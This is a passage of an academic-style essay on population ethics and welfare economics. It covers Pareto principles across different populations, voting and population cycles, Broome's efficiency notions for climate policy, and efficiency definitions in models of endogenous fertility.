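Moving from A to B takes £6,000 from the richest heir and gives £2,000 to each of the others, so it wins by three votes to one. The moves from B to C, from C to D, and from D back to A win by the same margin. Sakamoto notes that a Latin square like this one is enough to produce a cycle in voting, because a voter can fall from the top to the bottom in one step with only one vote against. In the population version, the person who falls must be absent from an outcome in between. The fall therefore takes two steps, and the shortest cycle is twice as long.

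A voting rule cannot produce a cycle, whatever the voters prefer, if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) defines this as the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. For n voters and a rule requiring q votes, the number is n/(n − q), rounded up. When q is n − 1, the number is n, because each of the smallest winning coalitions leaves out one voter and it takes n of them to leave out everybody.

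| Possible people or voters | Share who gain at each step | Options in the shortest voting cycle | States in the shortest population cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 75% | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 | 200 |

If one voter belongs to every winning coalition, the Nakamura number is infinite and the rule never cycles. Freixas and Kurz call such a voter a vetoer. Someone who exists in every state likewise prevents the almost-unanimity principle from producing cycles, since the principle applies only when she gains.

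The results in the table are somewhat reassuring. With a hundred possible people, the principle can't produce a cycle among fewer than 200 states, and governments rarely compare that many. Short cycles arise only in small groups, where the one person who doesn't gain is a large share of the group.

Voting cycles also become less common as the required majority rises. Balasko and Crès, in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, find that cycles are rare once the required majority exceeds 53 per cent. Sakamoto thinks the problem may be much more serious than such results suggest, because real options have a structure that makes some patterns of preference easy to produce. However the heirs divide the money, for example, someone can propose taking some from one heir and sharing it among the rest. It is less clear that population policies have a similar structure, since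 a cycle would require policies that remove each person in turn while making everyone else better off.

Okumura adds that cycles are rare at high thresholds because the rules leave many pairs of options unranked. The same is true of the almost-unanimity principle, which ranks two states only if everyone in the group, or everyone but one, gains.

The Pareto principle may look so safe because people confuse "most" with "all". Hedden's *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion* discusses a proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that we make this mistake when we compare populations. They call one population "almost better" than another if most of the permissible ways of ranking the two favour it. This relation can form cycles, just as majority voting can, and they suggest that we mistake it for real betterness. Unanimous gains can't form a cycle because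 each person's gains add up. But if each step can leave out a different person, nobody's gains have to add up over the whole cycle.

### Ties lead to a contradiction too

Sakamoto's second theorem is about states that seem equally good. Suppose that n − 1 people are equally well off in two states, and that the remaining person exists in only one of them. His principle of minimal almost Pareto indifference makes the two states equally good. With four people and the levels 5 and 6, it makes each state in this list equally as good as the next:

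1. (5, 5, 5, 5)
2. (∅, 5, 5, 5)
3. (6, 5, 5, 5)
4. (6, ∅, 5, 5)
5. (6, 6, 5, 5)
6. (6, 6, ∅, 5)
7. (6, 6, 6, 5)
8. (6, 6, 6, ∅)
9. (6, 6, 6, 6)

Indifference transitivity implies that the first and last states are equally good. But everyone is better off in the last, so weak Pareto ranks it above the first. The proof for n people works the same way, with 2n + 1 states. So no social ranking can satisfy all three of weak Pareto, indifference transitivity and minimal almost Pareto indifference.

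The principle about ties is more doubtful than the transitivity of indifference. The sugared coffee example might suggest giving up transitivity, but the coffee drinker is indifferent only because one grain of sugar is too little to taste. Sakamoto's argument works for any two levels, so we could replace every 6 with 600 and get the same contradiction without any small differences.

With strong Pareto, the first three states are enough, because the third is better than the first for one person and equally good for everyone else. Broome had used a similar three-state argument against the idea that adding a person is as good as not adding her across a range of wellbeing levels. He concluded that this can be true of at most one level. Sakamoto's longer chain needs only weak Pareto to reach a contradiction, so it also works against people who doubt strong Pareto.

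One way out is to hold that adding the person makes the world neither better nor worse, but that the two states are not equally good either. Another is to treat the comparison as vague, so that we can neither assert nor deny that either state is better. *Weighing Lives*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes both options. It covers Broome's 2004 book of the same name, which gives much of his argument in more detail. Both options remove the ties and so avoid the second theorem. The eight-state cycle contains no ties, so avoiding it means rejecting at least one of its strict improvements.

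### Is the principle as harmless as it looks?

Sakamoto describes his principle as harmless. The additions fit that description if a life at level 1 is worth living, since everyone other than the new person gains. The removals are harder to see as harmless. In the move from state 2 to state 1, three people gain one unit each, but the person who would have had the best life of the four never exists, and total well-being falls from 16 to 12.

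A removal is an obvious improvement only if the missing life counts for nothing. Many people think it does, at least when the life would have been ordinary. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it, although he ultimately rejects it. He adds that some people make an exception for extremely good lives. Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, shows how much neutrality implies if existing is neither better nor worse for someone than not existing. Suppose two states have the same number of people, and those who exist in both are equally well off in each. If one state can be better than another only by being better for someone, neither is better, even if the people who exist only in the first have wonderful lives and those who exist only in the second have terrible ones. The leading theories of population ethics, including those that rank states by total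 or average well-being, all reject neutrality about adding people.

A large number of winners doesn't make the removals better. If the levels are evenly spaced, the others' gains at each step add up to half the gap between the highest and lowest levels, however many people there are. Suppose there are a million possible people, with levels from 50 to 56. Each removal then gives 999,999 people about 0.000003 units each, or three units in total, but removes a life at level 56. If lives at that level are good and we can compare well-being between people, this is a bad exchange even though nearly everyone supports it.

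Sakamoto argues that people disagree widely about which lives are worth living, so there is a broad range of levels at which we can't say whether existing is better than not existing. His proof needs only the order of the levels, so he can make the steps small enough to build the whole cycle inside that range. This avoids the objection that a removal destroys a clearly good life or that an addition creates a clearly bad one. In each comparison, everyone else gains and the remaining person's existence is of uncertain value. Most people would probably call each of these changes an improvement, but the changes in a cycle can't all be improvements.

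Broome came to a similar conclusion about lives in a neutral range, where adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose we add a woman whose life falls in this range. We then lower one man's well-being and raise hers enough to make the change an improvement overall. The result isn't worse than the original state, although the man is worse off and the only other difference is a supposedly neutral addition. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out good and bad effects on other people. His argument requires weighing the man's loss against the woman's gain, whereas Sakamoto's needs no such comparison and so also applies to economists who refuse to compare well-being between people.

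Sakamoto infers that the Pareto principle can apply only to states with the same population. His theorem doesn't require this restriction, because we could accept the additions and reject all the removals. People could then join but never leave, which rules out cycles, just as it did for dominance from below when everyone preferred existing to not existing. Accepting only the removals would be just as consistent.

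Keeping only the additions is more attractive when the lives in question are clearly good, but it is hard to justify treating additions and removals differently within the uncertain range. If we give up both in that range, one person's existence or non-existence can prevent gains to everyone else from counting as an improvement, which Sakamoto calls a kind of veto.

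## Policies that change who is born

A climate policy that lasts for centuries changes the identity of nearly everyone born later. If a change can't count as an improvement when it affects whether even one person exists, the Pareto principle will rank very few climate policies. Yet some economists have used the principle to argue that the world could deal with climate change without anyone making a sacrifice.

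### The claim that nobody has to lose

The argument starts from the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit to other people that the person causing it has no reason to take into account. Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, illustrates it with two people who share an office. Tyler smokes five cigarettes a day, and Brittany would like him to smoke fewer. He would give up one for $4, and she would pay up to $10 for that, so they both gain at any price in between. Each further cigarette is harder for Tyler to give up and bothers Brittany less. He wants $6 to give up the third, which is exactly what she will pay. For the fourth he wants $7 and she will pay only $5, so they stop at two cigarettes a day. Until then, some deal always helps one of them and hurts neither.

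Greenhouse gas harms others as the smoke does, but the emitters and the people harmed have not made a deal. *Pareto Improving Climate Policies*, a working paper in economics, says most studies conclude that the present generation must consume less to limit climate change. But it adds that much of climate change results from a market failure, and correcting a market failure makes Pareto improvements possible.

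In *Efficiency and Future Generations*, Broome (2018) divides the standard theory into four lessons. A state is efficient if no other possible state dominates it.

1. An economy with an externality is, with unusual exceptions, inefficient.
2. Some efficient state dominates the one with the externality.
3. Making emitters pay a price equal to the harm they cause removes the inefficiency, even if the money never reaches the victims.
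4. With suitable transfers as well, the price can lead to an efficient state that nobody finds worse than the original.

The same lessons seem to apply between generations. People alive today will leave their successors buildings, machinery and a polluted atmosphere. If they moved some of their investment from conventional capital into windmills and insulation, they could consume as much as before and still leave a mix of capital and pollution that their successors would prefer.

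Broome doesn't claim that such a policy would be just or the best available. A Pareto improvement doesn't correct the injustice of harming other people with emissions, and cost-benefit studies suggest that the best response requires a sacrifice from the present generation. He concentrates on efficiency because it avoids comparing one person's gain with another's, and because decades of inaction show that the present generation is unwilling to make that sacrifice.

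The argument also depends on measuring costs and benefits by what people would pay or accept. Otherwise, costs can exceed benefits even when no deal would avoid making someone worse off. Kelleher imagines someone whose homemade vitamins lengthen her own life, while the fumes from making them shorten a neighbour's. If the neighbour loses more years than the maker gains, making the vitamins does more harm than good. But the neighbour may be too poor to pay her to stop, so there may be no deal that suits them both.

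### The person who would have gained is never born

Even with that measure, the first lesson fails once a policy changes who exists. In this example Ann is alive today, and Ben and Cara are possible future people:

| State | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 5 | 4 | ∅ |
| Low emissions, in the textbook | 5 | 6 | ∅ |
| Low emissions, in practice | 5 | ∅ | 6 |

In the textbook comparison of the first two rows, Ben gains and nobody loses, so high emissions are inefficient. But cutting emissions means moving goods and people around, which changes who is conceived. The result is the third row, where Ben, whose gain was the only reason for the policy, is never born. Broome concludes that we have no reason to think the third state dominates the first "from below", that is, by the preferences of the people who live in the first. The high-emissions state may therefore be efficient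 despite the externality.

Narrow dominance does not help. Ann is the only person who exists in both the first state and the third, and she is equally well off in each, so narrow dominance does not rank the two states. If low emissions raised her level to 5.1, narrow dominance would favour them, but it would still do so if Cara's level were 1 instead of 6.

Kelleher had made a similar objection three years earlier, in terms of what people would pay. The people who will live two centuries from now if emissions continue would pay nothing for a serious change of energy policy, since they would never exist under it. The people who would live instead if the policy changed would pay a good deal for it. Once the change was under way, the first group would want to pay to reverse it. Whichever policy we choose, some possible people win and others lose, so Kelleher calls the two policies "Pareto noncomparable".

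Kelleher then tries to defend the sacrifice-free solution in another way. If a policy cannot make someone worse off by ensuring that she never exists, the present generation could cut its emissions, compensate itself by leaving less capital behind, and make nobody worse off. This seems right, but continuing to emit would also make nobody worse off, because the people who would have lived under the other policy never exist. Kelleher accepts that his argument leaves open why climate change is a serious problem, and he answers by appealing to a duty to make the world better, whoever lives in it. The case for cutting emissions therefore rests on that duty rather than on the absence of losers.

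### Matching people by position

One response is to compare the lives in the two states without asking whose lives they are. In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed a relation that does this. State A Suppes-dominates state B if we can pair each person in A with a different person in B, leaving nobody out, so that everyone in A is at least as well off as her partner and someone is better off. The paired people can be strangers to each other, as here:

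| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 6 | 3 | 9 | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Low emissions | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The two states have nobody in common. If person 4 is paired with person 3, person 5 with person 2, and person 6 with person 1, the welfare levels are 9, 4 and 7 under low emissions and 9, 3 and 6 under high emissions. The low-emissions level is equal in the first pair and higher in the other two, so the low-emissions state Suppes-dominates the high-emissions state.

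We can find such a pairing, if there is one, by listing the people in each state from worst off to best off and matching them place by place. Here (4, 7, 9) is higher than (3, 6, 9) in the first two places and equal in the third. If this pairing fails, so does every other. This is because if some pairing works, the two worst-off people in A have partners in B who are no better off than the second-worst-off person in A, so the second-lowest level in B can't be higher than the second-lowest in A. The same reasoning applies to every other place.

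Anyone who accepts Strong Pareto, transitivity and Broome's wider form of anonymity, which lets ∅ swap places with a number, must also accept these verdicts. Suppes dominance can't form cycles, because the sum of the levels rises at every step. It doesn't rank the colony's three plans, each of which has one person at 2 and one at 1. It also doesn't rank any state in Sakamoto's eight-state example above its neighbour, because one of the two states has three people and the other has four.

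Broome thinks this is the best way to define efficiency in terms of how well off people are, but he has two objections. How well someone's life goes depends on her own nature as well as on her material conditions. Suppose that person 5 is innately miserable and would be at 2 however much she had, while the cleaner air puts person 6 at 8. The lists are then (2, 8, 9) and (3, 6, 9), and neither dominates. The high-emissions state could be Suppes-efficient simply because cutting emissions happens to bring someone like person 5 into existence. Broome argues that even if we count preventing her life as a benefit of emissions that offsets their harm, the harm is still there, and a notion of efficiency should be able to express it.

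He calls a case like this unlikely, though impossible to rule out. That may be fair for efficiency in his sense, since a state is efficient only if no possible state dominates it, and there are a great many possible states. But any one policy looks likely to fail, because it has to match or improve on the worst life among billions of future people, then the second-worst, and so on. The worst lives often depend on rare illnesses and accidents unrelated to the climate.

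Broome's other objection is that a policy that leads to even one extra birth leaves somebody without a partner in the other state. To compare states of different sizes, we would need a theory of how the number of people affects the value of a state, and philosophers have not reached even a basic consensus on one.

### Is it still a Pareto principle?

Some philosophers call a principle about positions "anonymous Pareto", but philosophers disagree about whether it is a Pareto principle. Temkin reads the idea that outcomes matter by affecting people as a Pareto principle about particular people, much like narrow dominance. On this reading, if two situations have no one in common, the idea gives us no reason to prefer either. The factors that matter in judging a situation then depend on what we compare it with, so "better than" may not be transitive.

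Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, calls this reading peculiar and optional. He offers another that he thinks has an equal right to the name. On this second reading, lives are slots, and one situation is better than another if it has some better slots occupied and no worse ones, whoever occupies them. Dancy prefers a third reading, on which we score each course of events separately by the good and harm done to people within it. Neither alternative threatens transitivity, since neither depends on who would have existed otherwise.

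He is right about transitivity, but the slot principle does not preserve most people's reason for accepting the Pareto principle, which is that nobody loses. If the same two people are at (9, 4) in one state and (3, 8) in the other, the slot principle favours the first state, just as anonymity and Strong Pareto did together, although the second person is four units worse off there and has reason to object. This ranking may well be correct, but it sets one person's loss against another's gain, which the Pareto principle was supposed to let economists avoid. Dancy's version also leaves unclear whether an extra slot of middling quality counts as a better slot or a worse one.

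### Leaving future people enough resources

Broome's own proposal is to stop comparing the lives of future people and compare what is available to them. He uses "present people" in a stretched sense, for everyone who exists in every possible state, including people who are not yet born but will be whatever we do. Everyone else is a "future" person. State A *crudely constrained dominates* state B if:

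- some present person prefers A, and none of them prefers B; and
- for every good, the total that future people consume is no smaller in A than in B.

For private goods, we add up what each person consumes, so if five billion people each consume a kilo of rice, the total is five billion kilos. We count public goods and bads only once, because everyone shares them. If the world emits 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, everybody suffers the same 20 billion tonnes.

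This relation can't form cycles, for the same reason that Strong Pareto improvements can't in a fixed population. Present people exist in every state, so someone who gains at the first step has a preference at every later step too, and none of those steps is worse for her. She therefore prefers the last state to the first, and they can't be the same state. (The proof relies again on Broome's assumption that each person's preferences stay the same from state to state.)

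The first lesson also holds again, provided the externality harms some present people, as greenhouse gas does. Present people could agree among themselves to give up some private goods in exchange for lower emissions, leaving future people with the same private goods and a cleaner atmosphere.

Broome calls this version crude because it misses what he regards as the main inefficiency, which is that the present generation is leaving too much conventional capital and too much pollution. A plan to leave somewhat less capital and much less pollution fails the test, because future people would have less of one good. So he replaces the second condition. Each state B now has a *constraint set* of bundles of goods, each of which would in some sense do future people at least as much good as what they get in B. State A *constrained dominates* B if A is a Pareto improvement for present people and gives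 future people one of the bundles in B's constraint set. The set must include every bundle with at least as much of each good as B provides, but otherwise we can judge what is beneficial however we like. The proof about cycles still works, since it doesn't use the constraint.

To recover the third and fourth lessons, which concern carbon prices, Broome needs a constraint set based on preferences. This set contains every bundle that we could divide among the future people in B without giving anyone a share she likes less than what she has in B.

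### What constrained dominance permits

Suppose high emissions would lead to two future people, Gita and Hugo, with 10 units of food each and a shared pollution level of 8. Each would accept 3 fewer units of food if pollution fell to 4. The constraint set then includes a total of 14 units of food with pollution at 4, because Gita and Hugo could take 7 units each and be no less satisfied.

| State | Future people | Their food in total | Food each | Pollution |
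|---|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | Gita, Hugo | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Clean-up | Iris, Jack, Kim | 15 | 5 | 4 |

In the clean-up state, present people leave 15 units of food instead of 20. They spend three of the five units they save on reducing pollution and eat the other two. They gain, and 15 units is more than the 14 required, so the clean-up state constrained dominates the high-emissions state. But the clean-up also leads to three future people instead of two, and each gets 5 units of food. If Iris, Jack and Kim have the same tastes and natures as Gita and Hugo, they would each need 7 units to be as well off, so every future person in the clean-up state is worse off than every future person in the high-emissions state.

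Broome raises this objection himself and says it could be severe. We could deal with the example by requiring enough resources for each person instead of enough in total. That would not help if the future people in the clean-up state were innately miserable.

The preference-based version has a further problem, because it judges each bundle by the preferences of whoever would live in the state it replaces. Consider three states with one future person in each, a different person every time:

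| State | Food | Pollution | What the future person thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | One more unit of food makes up for one more unit of pollution |
| Second | 13 | 8 | One unit less pollution makes up for three units less food |
| Third | 4 | 5 | |

Suppose that present people gain a little at each step. The second state has three more units of food and three more units of pollution than the first. It constrained dominates the first because the first future person considers the extra food enough to make up for the extra pollution. The third state has nine fewer units of food and three fewer units of pollution than the second, and it dominates the second because the second future person would accept that trade. But the third state doesn't dominate the first, since it has six fewer units of food and the same pollution. So the relation is not transitive, though it is acyclic, and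 a series of approved changes can leave future people with less. The crude version avoids this because a total that doesn't fall at any step can't be lower at the end.

A smaller difficulty is that Broome can't prove the second lesson for constrained dominance, because a series of improvements may get closer and closer to an efficient state that isn't itself possible. He thinks that getting as close as we like is good enough in practice. Another small difficulty is that nobody can consult future people, so a carbon price can respond only to what we expect them to want. Broome compares this to a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that someone will fell centuries from now. Her choice depends on what she thinks the next owner will pay, which depends on what that owner expects the following one to pay, and the people who finally buy the timber may want the other species.

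Constrained dominance also counts a policy as an improvement only if some present person gains from it. If people today kept their consumption the same but shifted their investment so that everyone in later centuries lived far better, constrained dominance would not rank the result above what we have now.

A fairly modest version of the original claim remains, which is that correcting the externality can make some present people better off and none worse off, while leaving resources that are at least as good by the chosen standard. Broome acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee that future people will be as well off as those who would have lived without the policy. The claim still works as an appeal to the self-interest of people alive today, but it is a weak account of what we owe to later generations, since a policy could meet these conditions and leave them all worse off.

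### Comparing well-being in the future and preferences in the present

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Evaluating Climate Policies by the Pareto Principle*, treat existing and future people separately, as Broome does, but go back to using well-being for future people. They assume that there will be infinitely many future people, whose identities we can't observe, and set out conditions under which it doesn't matter where or when each of them lives. We can then compare future people by rank, from the worst off upwards, which economists call the Suppes–Sen principle. They define state A as dominating state B if A is at least as good by the Pareto principle for existing people and at least as good by the Suppes–Sen principle for future people, and strictly better on at least one.

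With a handful of people, it works like this. Ann and Ben exist now, and the future people are different in each state:

| State | Ann | Ben | Future people, worst off first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 6 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 4, 7, 9 |
| Z | 7 | 8 | 2, 8, 9 |

Y dominates X although no existing person gains, so under this relation a policy can count as an improvement even if all its benefits come later. Z does not dominate X, even though Ann and Ben both do better in Z, because the worst-off future person is at 2 in Z and at 3 in X. So a policy that benefits existing people but leaves everyone in the future worse off can't count as an improvement, although it could under constrained dominance.

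The relation also can't form cycles. Each step makes at least one part strictly better and neither part worse, so a chain of steps can never return to its starting point.

It shares the weakness Broome found in Suppes dominance, since a single innately miserable person near the bottom of the list can block an otherwise excellent policy. Unequal numbers are no longer an obstacle, but only on the assumption that the future population is infinite whatever we do. If humanity will eventually die out, a climate policy may well change how many people live before then, and that obstacle returns. Infinite populations also raise a separate problem, which Asheim and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper. A strong form of anonymity for such populations, combined with four axioms they call "rather innocent", implies that adding people can never have positive social value.

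Zuber's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the 2022 paper as under revision for *Social Choice and Welfare*. Asheim lists what appears to be the new version, dated 3 March 2026 and titled *Evaluating intergenerational consequences by dominance*. It keeps the old subtitle, "Efficiency when future identities are unobservable". Dropping the Pareto principle from the title seems right, since half of the definition is about positions and not about gains to anybody.

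### Counting how many people hold each position

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, go further and leave identities out of the description. They imagine a social planner thinking about humanity 200 years from now, when everyone affected will be someone not yet conceived today. The planner starts with a set of positions, each containing whatever she thinks is relevant about a life, such as income, health or its whole course. A population profile records only how many people are in each position. For example, ten billion people living in comfort and twenty billion going hungry are two different profiles.

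They assume three things about the planner's ranking of profiles:

- Weak order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Union: profile I is at least as good as profile J exactly when I plus K is at least as good as J plus K, for any further group of people K.
- Archimedeanity: if K is better than L, then enough copies of K, added to any profile I, make it better than any profile J with the same number of copies of L.

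The union axiom allows the planner to ignore people whom her choice doesn't affect, such as the inhabitants of a distant country. The axiom rules out ranking populations by their average. One person at level 8 has a higher average than two people at levels 6 and 9, who average 7.5. Adding two people at level 1 to each population reverses the order, because the averages become about 3.3 and 4.25.

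Rusonik and Gilboa prove that a ranking satisfies the three axioms if and only if we can give each position a number, called its utility, so that the better of two profiles always has the higher total. The main idea of the proof is geometric. By the union axiom, only the difference between two profiles matters, so each comparison becomes a list of how many people to add to or remove from each position. If two such changes are both improvements, so is making them together. The proof then extends the counts to fractions, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that a small enough adjustment can't turn an improvement into a change for the worse. A flat surface therefore separates the improvements from the changes for the worse, and its slope in each direction gives the utility of the corresponding position.

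The utilities are unique apart from the unit of measurement, so the planner can't choose where zero falls. A position has zero utility if she is indifferent to adding a person in it. Economists call this a critical level. If comfort has a utility of 3 and hunger 1, she ranks ten billion comfortable people (a total of 30 billion) above twenty billion hungry people (a total of 20 billion). She would rank the hungry population higher if it exceeded thirty billion. If hunger has negative utility, she ranks the ten billion comfortable people above any number of hungry people.

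Archimedeanity is the most demanding of the three axioms. Most people would think it better to be alive than dead, and a little better to earn $1,100 a month than $1,000. The axiom implies that enough of these small raises, spread across different people, outweigh one person's death. Rusonik and Gilboa regard it as the key to deciding where adding up utilities is reasonable, and they do not present the theorem as an argument for doing so everywhere. The Union axiom is doubtful if people envy or sympathise with each other. The planner can include people's comparisons with others in the positions, but she must then be able to rank strange profiles, such as a society of two people who each earn half as much as the other.

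The theorem's first axiom assumes transitivity, so the theorem rules out cycles without explaining why they are impossible. It also doesn't assume any form of the Pareto principle, so the planner need not give a higher number to a position that is better for the person in it. If she does, her ranking will agree with Suppes dominance wherever that applies, and it will also cover populations of different sizes. But she has to decide how much each kind of life is worth compared with every other, and someone who can do that no longer needs a concept of efficiency.

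In the eight-state example, if the planner's utilities equal the levels of well-being, the total is 12 in the states with three people and 16 in those with four, so she accepts the four changes that add a person and rejects the four that remove one. If she instead subtracts 5 from each level because she thinks only lives above 5 make the world better, the totals become −3 with three people and −4 with four, so she accepts the removals and rejects the additions.

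## Efficiency when parents choose how many children to have

Economists who study fertility have to compare populations of different sizes, because their models explain the number of births. They also want to know whether a country has too many births or too few, a question the ordinary Pareto principle can't settle. In *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007) proposed two definitions of efficiency that could settle it.

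Their models start with a first generation already alive. Each person can have children, up to some maximum, and those children can have children too. An allocation specifies who is born and what each person consumes. It is feasible if there are enough resources for it.

- An allocation is A-efficient if no other feasible allocation is better for someone alive in both and worse for no one alive in both. This is efficiency judged by narrow dominance, and the A stands for "alive".
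- To define P-efficiency, we first give every potential person a utility for the allocations in which she is never born. An allocation is P-efficient if no other feasible allocation is better for some potential person and at least as good for all the others.

A-efficiency avoids having to say how good or bad it is never to exist, whereas P-efficiency requires a number for it.

Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006) give an example in slides also titled *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*. A parent has 100 units of goods and uses 24 to raise each child. She and her children consume the rest. Her utility is the square root of her own consumption plus the square root of each child's, so for any number of children she prefers equal shares.

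| Children | Each person consumes | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 38 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.6 |

The parent most prefers having two children, and that allocation is A-efficient. Having one child with equal shares is also A-efficient, because every alternative would hurt the parent or that child. Any other division between them would hurt one of them, and having no children would be worse for the parent. If she had a second child and still gave 38 units to the first, she would have only 14 left for herself and the younger child, and her utility would fall to about 11.5.

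The two definitions can lead to very different conclusions about population size. In another example from the slides, each child has a fixed income that the parent can't redistribute. The parent's favourite number of children is then the only A-efficient one. If the children would be better off alive than unborn, every number from the parent's favourite up to the maximum is P-efficient. If they would be worse off alive, every number from zero up to the parent's favourite is P-efficient.

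### Why an efficient allocation exists although dominance can cycle

Golosov and colleagues acknowledge that A-dominance is not transitive. It can also form cycles, as in the colony with three plans. If those plans were the only feasible ones, none would be A-efficient. Yet their models nearly always have an A-efficient allocation, because the first generation is alive in every allocation. The argument goes like this:

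1. Give each member of the first generation a positive weight. For each feasible allocation, multiply their utilities by these weights and add up the results.
2. Suppose that exactly one allocation, z, has the highest total.
3. Suppose also that another allocation, y, A-dominates z. Everyone in the first generation is alive in both, so none of them is worse off in y.
4. The total for y is therefore at least as high as the total for z.
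5. But z alone has the highest total, so the total for y must be lower. This is a contradiction, so no allocation A-dominates z.

A loss to one member of the first generation is enough to prevent y from dominating, even if later generations do much better in y. For the same reason, if a founder of the colony were slightly better off under plan u, the colony's cycle would break and u would be A-efficient.

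The argument fails if several allocations tie for the highest total, as they would if the founder were equally well off under all three plans. In the *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"* (2007), Golosov, Jones and Tertilt deal with ties by slightly changing the first generation's utilities. They pick one of the tied allocations and subtract a small amount from the utility of every other allocation, depending on how much that allocation differs from the chosen one. The chosen allocation then alone has the highest total and is A-efficient in the altered economy. This is what economists mean by saying that an A-efficient allocation "generically" exists.

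Ties are not always accidental, however. A parent who cares equally about all her possible children would be indifferent between the colony's three plans, since each produces one child at 2 and one at 1. Such ties can produce a cycle when the available plans force her to treat children unequally, but not when her favourite allocations treat all the children alike. In that case, a child who exists in two of those allocations is equally well off in both.

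### Choosing the number of children when people pollute

The supplement also analyzes an economy in which each extra person adds to pollution. In the first period, many identical parents each divide one unit of goods between their own consumption and raising n children, where n need not be a whole number. Each parent cares about how well her children do. In the second period, the children work and consume, and their combined output causes pollution that hurts all of them. Golosov and colleagues look for efficient allocations that are symmetric, meaning that they treat people in the same generation alike.

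The first step is to find the efficient level of output for each possible number of children, n. Output is efficient when the value of one more unit to the person who consumes it equals the labour it requires plus the harm its pollution does to everyone. Each child's utility at that level of output, V(n), falls as n rises because a larger population pollutes more. A parent's utility, U(n), includes the cost of raising children and her concern for them, and it is highest at a single number of children, nA.

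If parents have more than nA children, the allocation is not A-efficient, because reducing the number to nA is better for the parents and for the children who are still born. If they have fewer than nA, adding a few children can make the parents better off without hurting the existing children, as long as the added children work more so that the others can work less. So nA is the only number of children possible in a symmetric A-efficient allocation.

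These invented figures for whole numbers of children follow the same pattern. The last column assumes that never being born has a utility of zero.

| Children per parent | Parent's utility | Each child's utility | A-efficient | P-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 5 | No | No |
| 2 | 91 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 62 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | −1 | No | No |

Moving from three children to two helps the parent and the two remaining children, but under P-efficiency the third child loses one unit, so the move is not an improvement. Moving from one child to two is an improvement under both definitions. The two children's utilities add up to 6, so the elder can stay at 5 and the younger can have 1 rather than zero.

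A planner who aims for A-efficiency therefore gets a single answer, the number of children that parents would want if output were at its efficient level. One who aims for P-efficiency learns only that the number should be at least that high and that the children's lives should not be worse than never being born. The choice of definition can also determine whether the government should tax or subsidise children. A tax on output can correct how much each person pollutes, but parents still ignore the pollution that an additional child will cause, so the government must also tax children to reach the A-efficient allocation. To reach P-efficient allocations with more children, it may have to subsidise children instead.

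### Birth order and birth date

These models identify a potential person by their parents and birth order. For example, (1, 2, 1) is the first child of the second child of person 1. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019) show in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility* that identifying people this way has large effects.

They imagine a couple who would like two children, the first to be called Alex and the second Robin. In the initial allocation, the couple have only Alex, born in November 2018, and leave everything to Alex. If birth order determines identity, the first child is Alex whenever that child is born. Having Robin as well would leave Alex with less, so it would not be an improvement. If birth date determines identity, the couple could instead have had two children on other dates, neither of whom would be the Alex born in November 2018. This would be an improvement, because the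 parents would be better off and no child would exist in both allocations to be made worse off.

The same thing happens in the example with 100 units of goods. The allocation with one child who consumes 38 units is A-efficient by birth order. By birth date, an allocation with two other children who consume 17.3 each dominates it, because only the parent exists in both allocations and her utility rises from 12.3 to 12.5. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove that if parents have enough possible dates to replace all their children, an allocation is A-efficient by birth date exactly when it is the favourite of the founder, the first parent in the family line. The founder can always replace descendants who don't do as she wishes with others who do.

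Identifying people by birth date fits the non-identity effect much better than identifying them by birth order, but it makes A-efficiency almost useless as a test of how parents treat their children. Using birth order gives the eldest child some protection, but only because it treats whoever is born first as the same person in every allocation.

### When efficiency conflicts with children's rights

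A-efficiency can also require parents to take part of their children's earnings. Suppose that each child in the same example will earn 15 units as an adult, and that the parent can borrow against those earnings at no interest. The table compares the outcome if the children keep their earnings with the one the parent would choose if she could leave them her debts. The table allows fractions of a child, as Pérez-Nievas and colleagues do.

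| | Children | Each child consumes | Parent consumes | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children keep their earnings | 3.8 | 15 | 9.6 | 17.7 |
| Parent can leave debts | 5.1 | 9 | 9 | 18.2 |

The second allocation dominates the first if children are identified by birth date and are all different people, but not if they are identified by birth order, because the children who exist in both would then lose 6 units each. The first allocation is still not A-efficient, because the parent could leave its children with 15 units each and have slightly more children, about 3.80 instead of 3.77, with only the additional ones inheriting debts and consuming 9. She would gain a little, and no one who exists in the first allocation would lose.

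Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whichever way we identify people, A-efficiency requires the youngest children in every family to use most of their income to serve the founder's wishes instead of their own. If parents care about their children but not their grandchildren, some people in each later generation must have almost nothing. When we identify people by birth date, everyone from the grandchildren's generation onwards hands over all their income, and the economy collapses.

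The results for birth order depend partly on allowing fractions of a child. Adding 0.03 of a child takes few resources, but adding a whole one may not be worth it to the parent, so more allocations are A-efficient when families can have only whole numbers of children. The result for birth dates doesn't depend on fractions.

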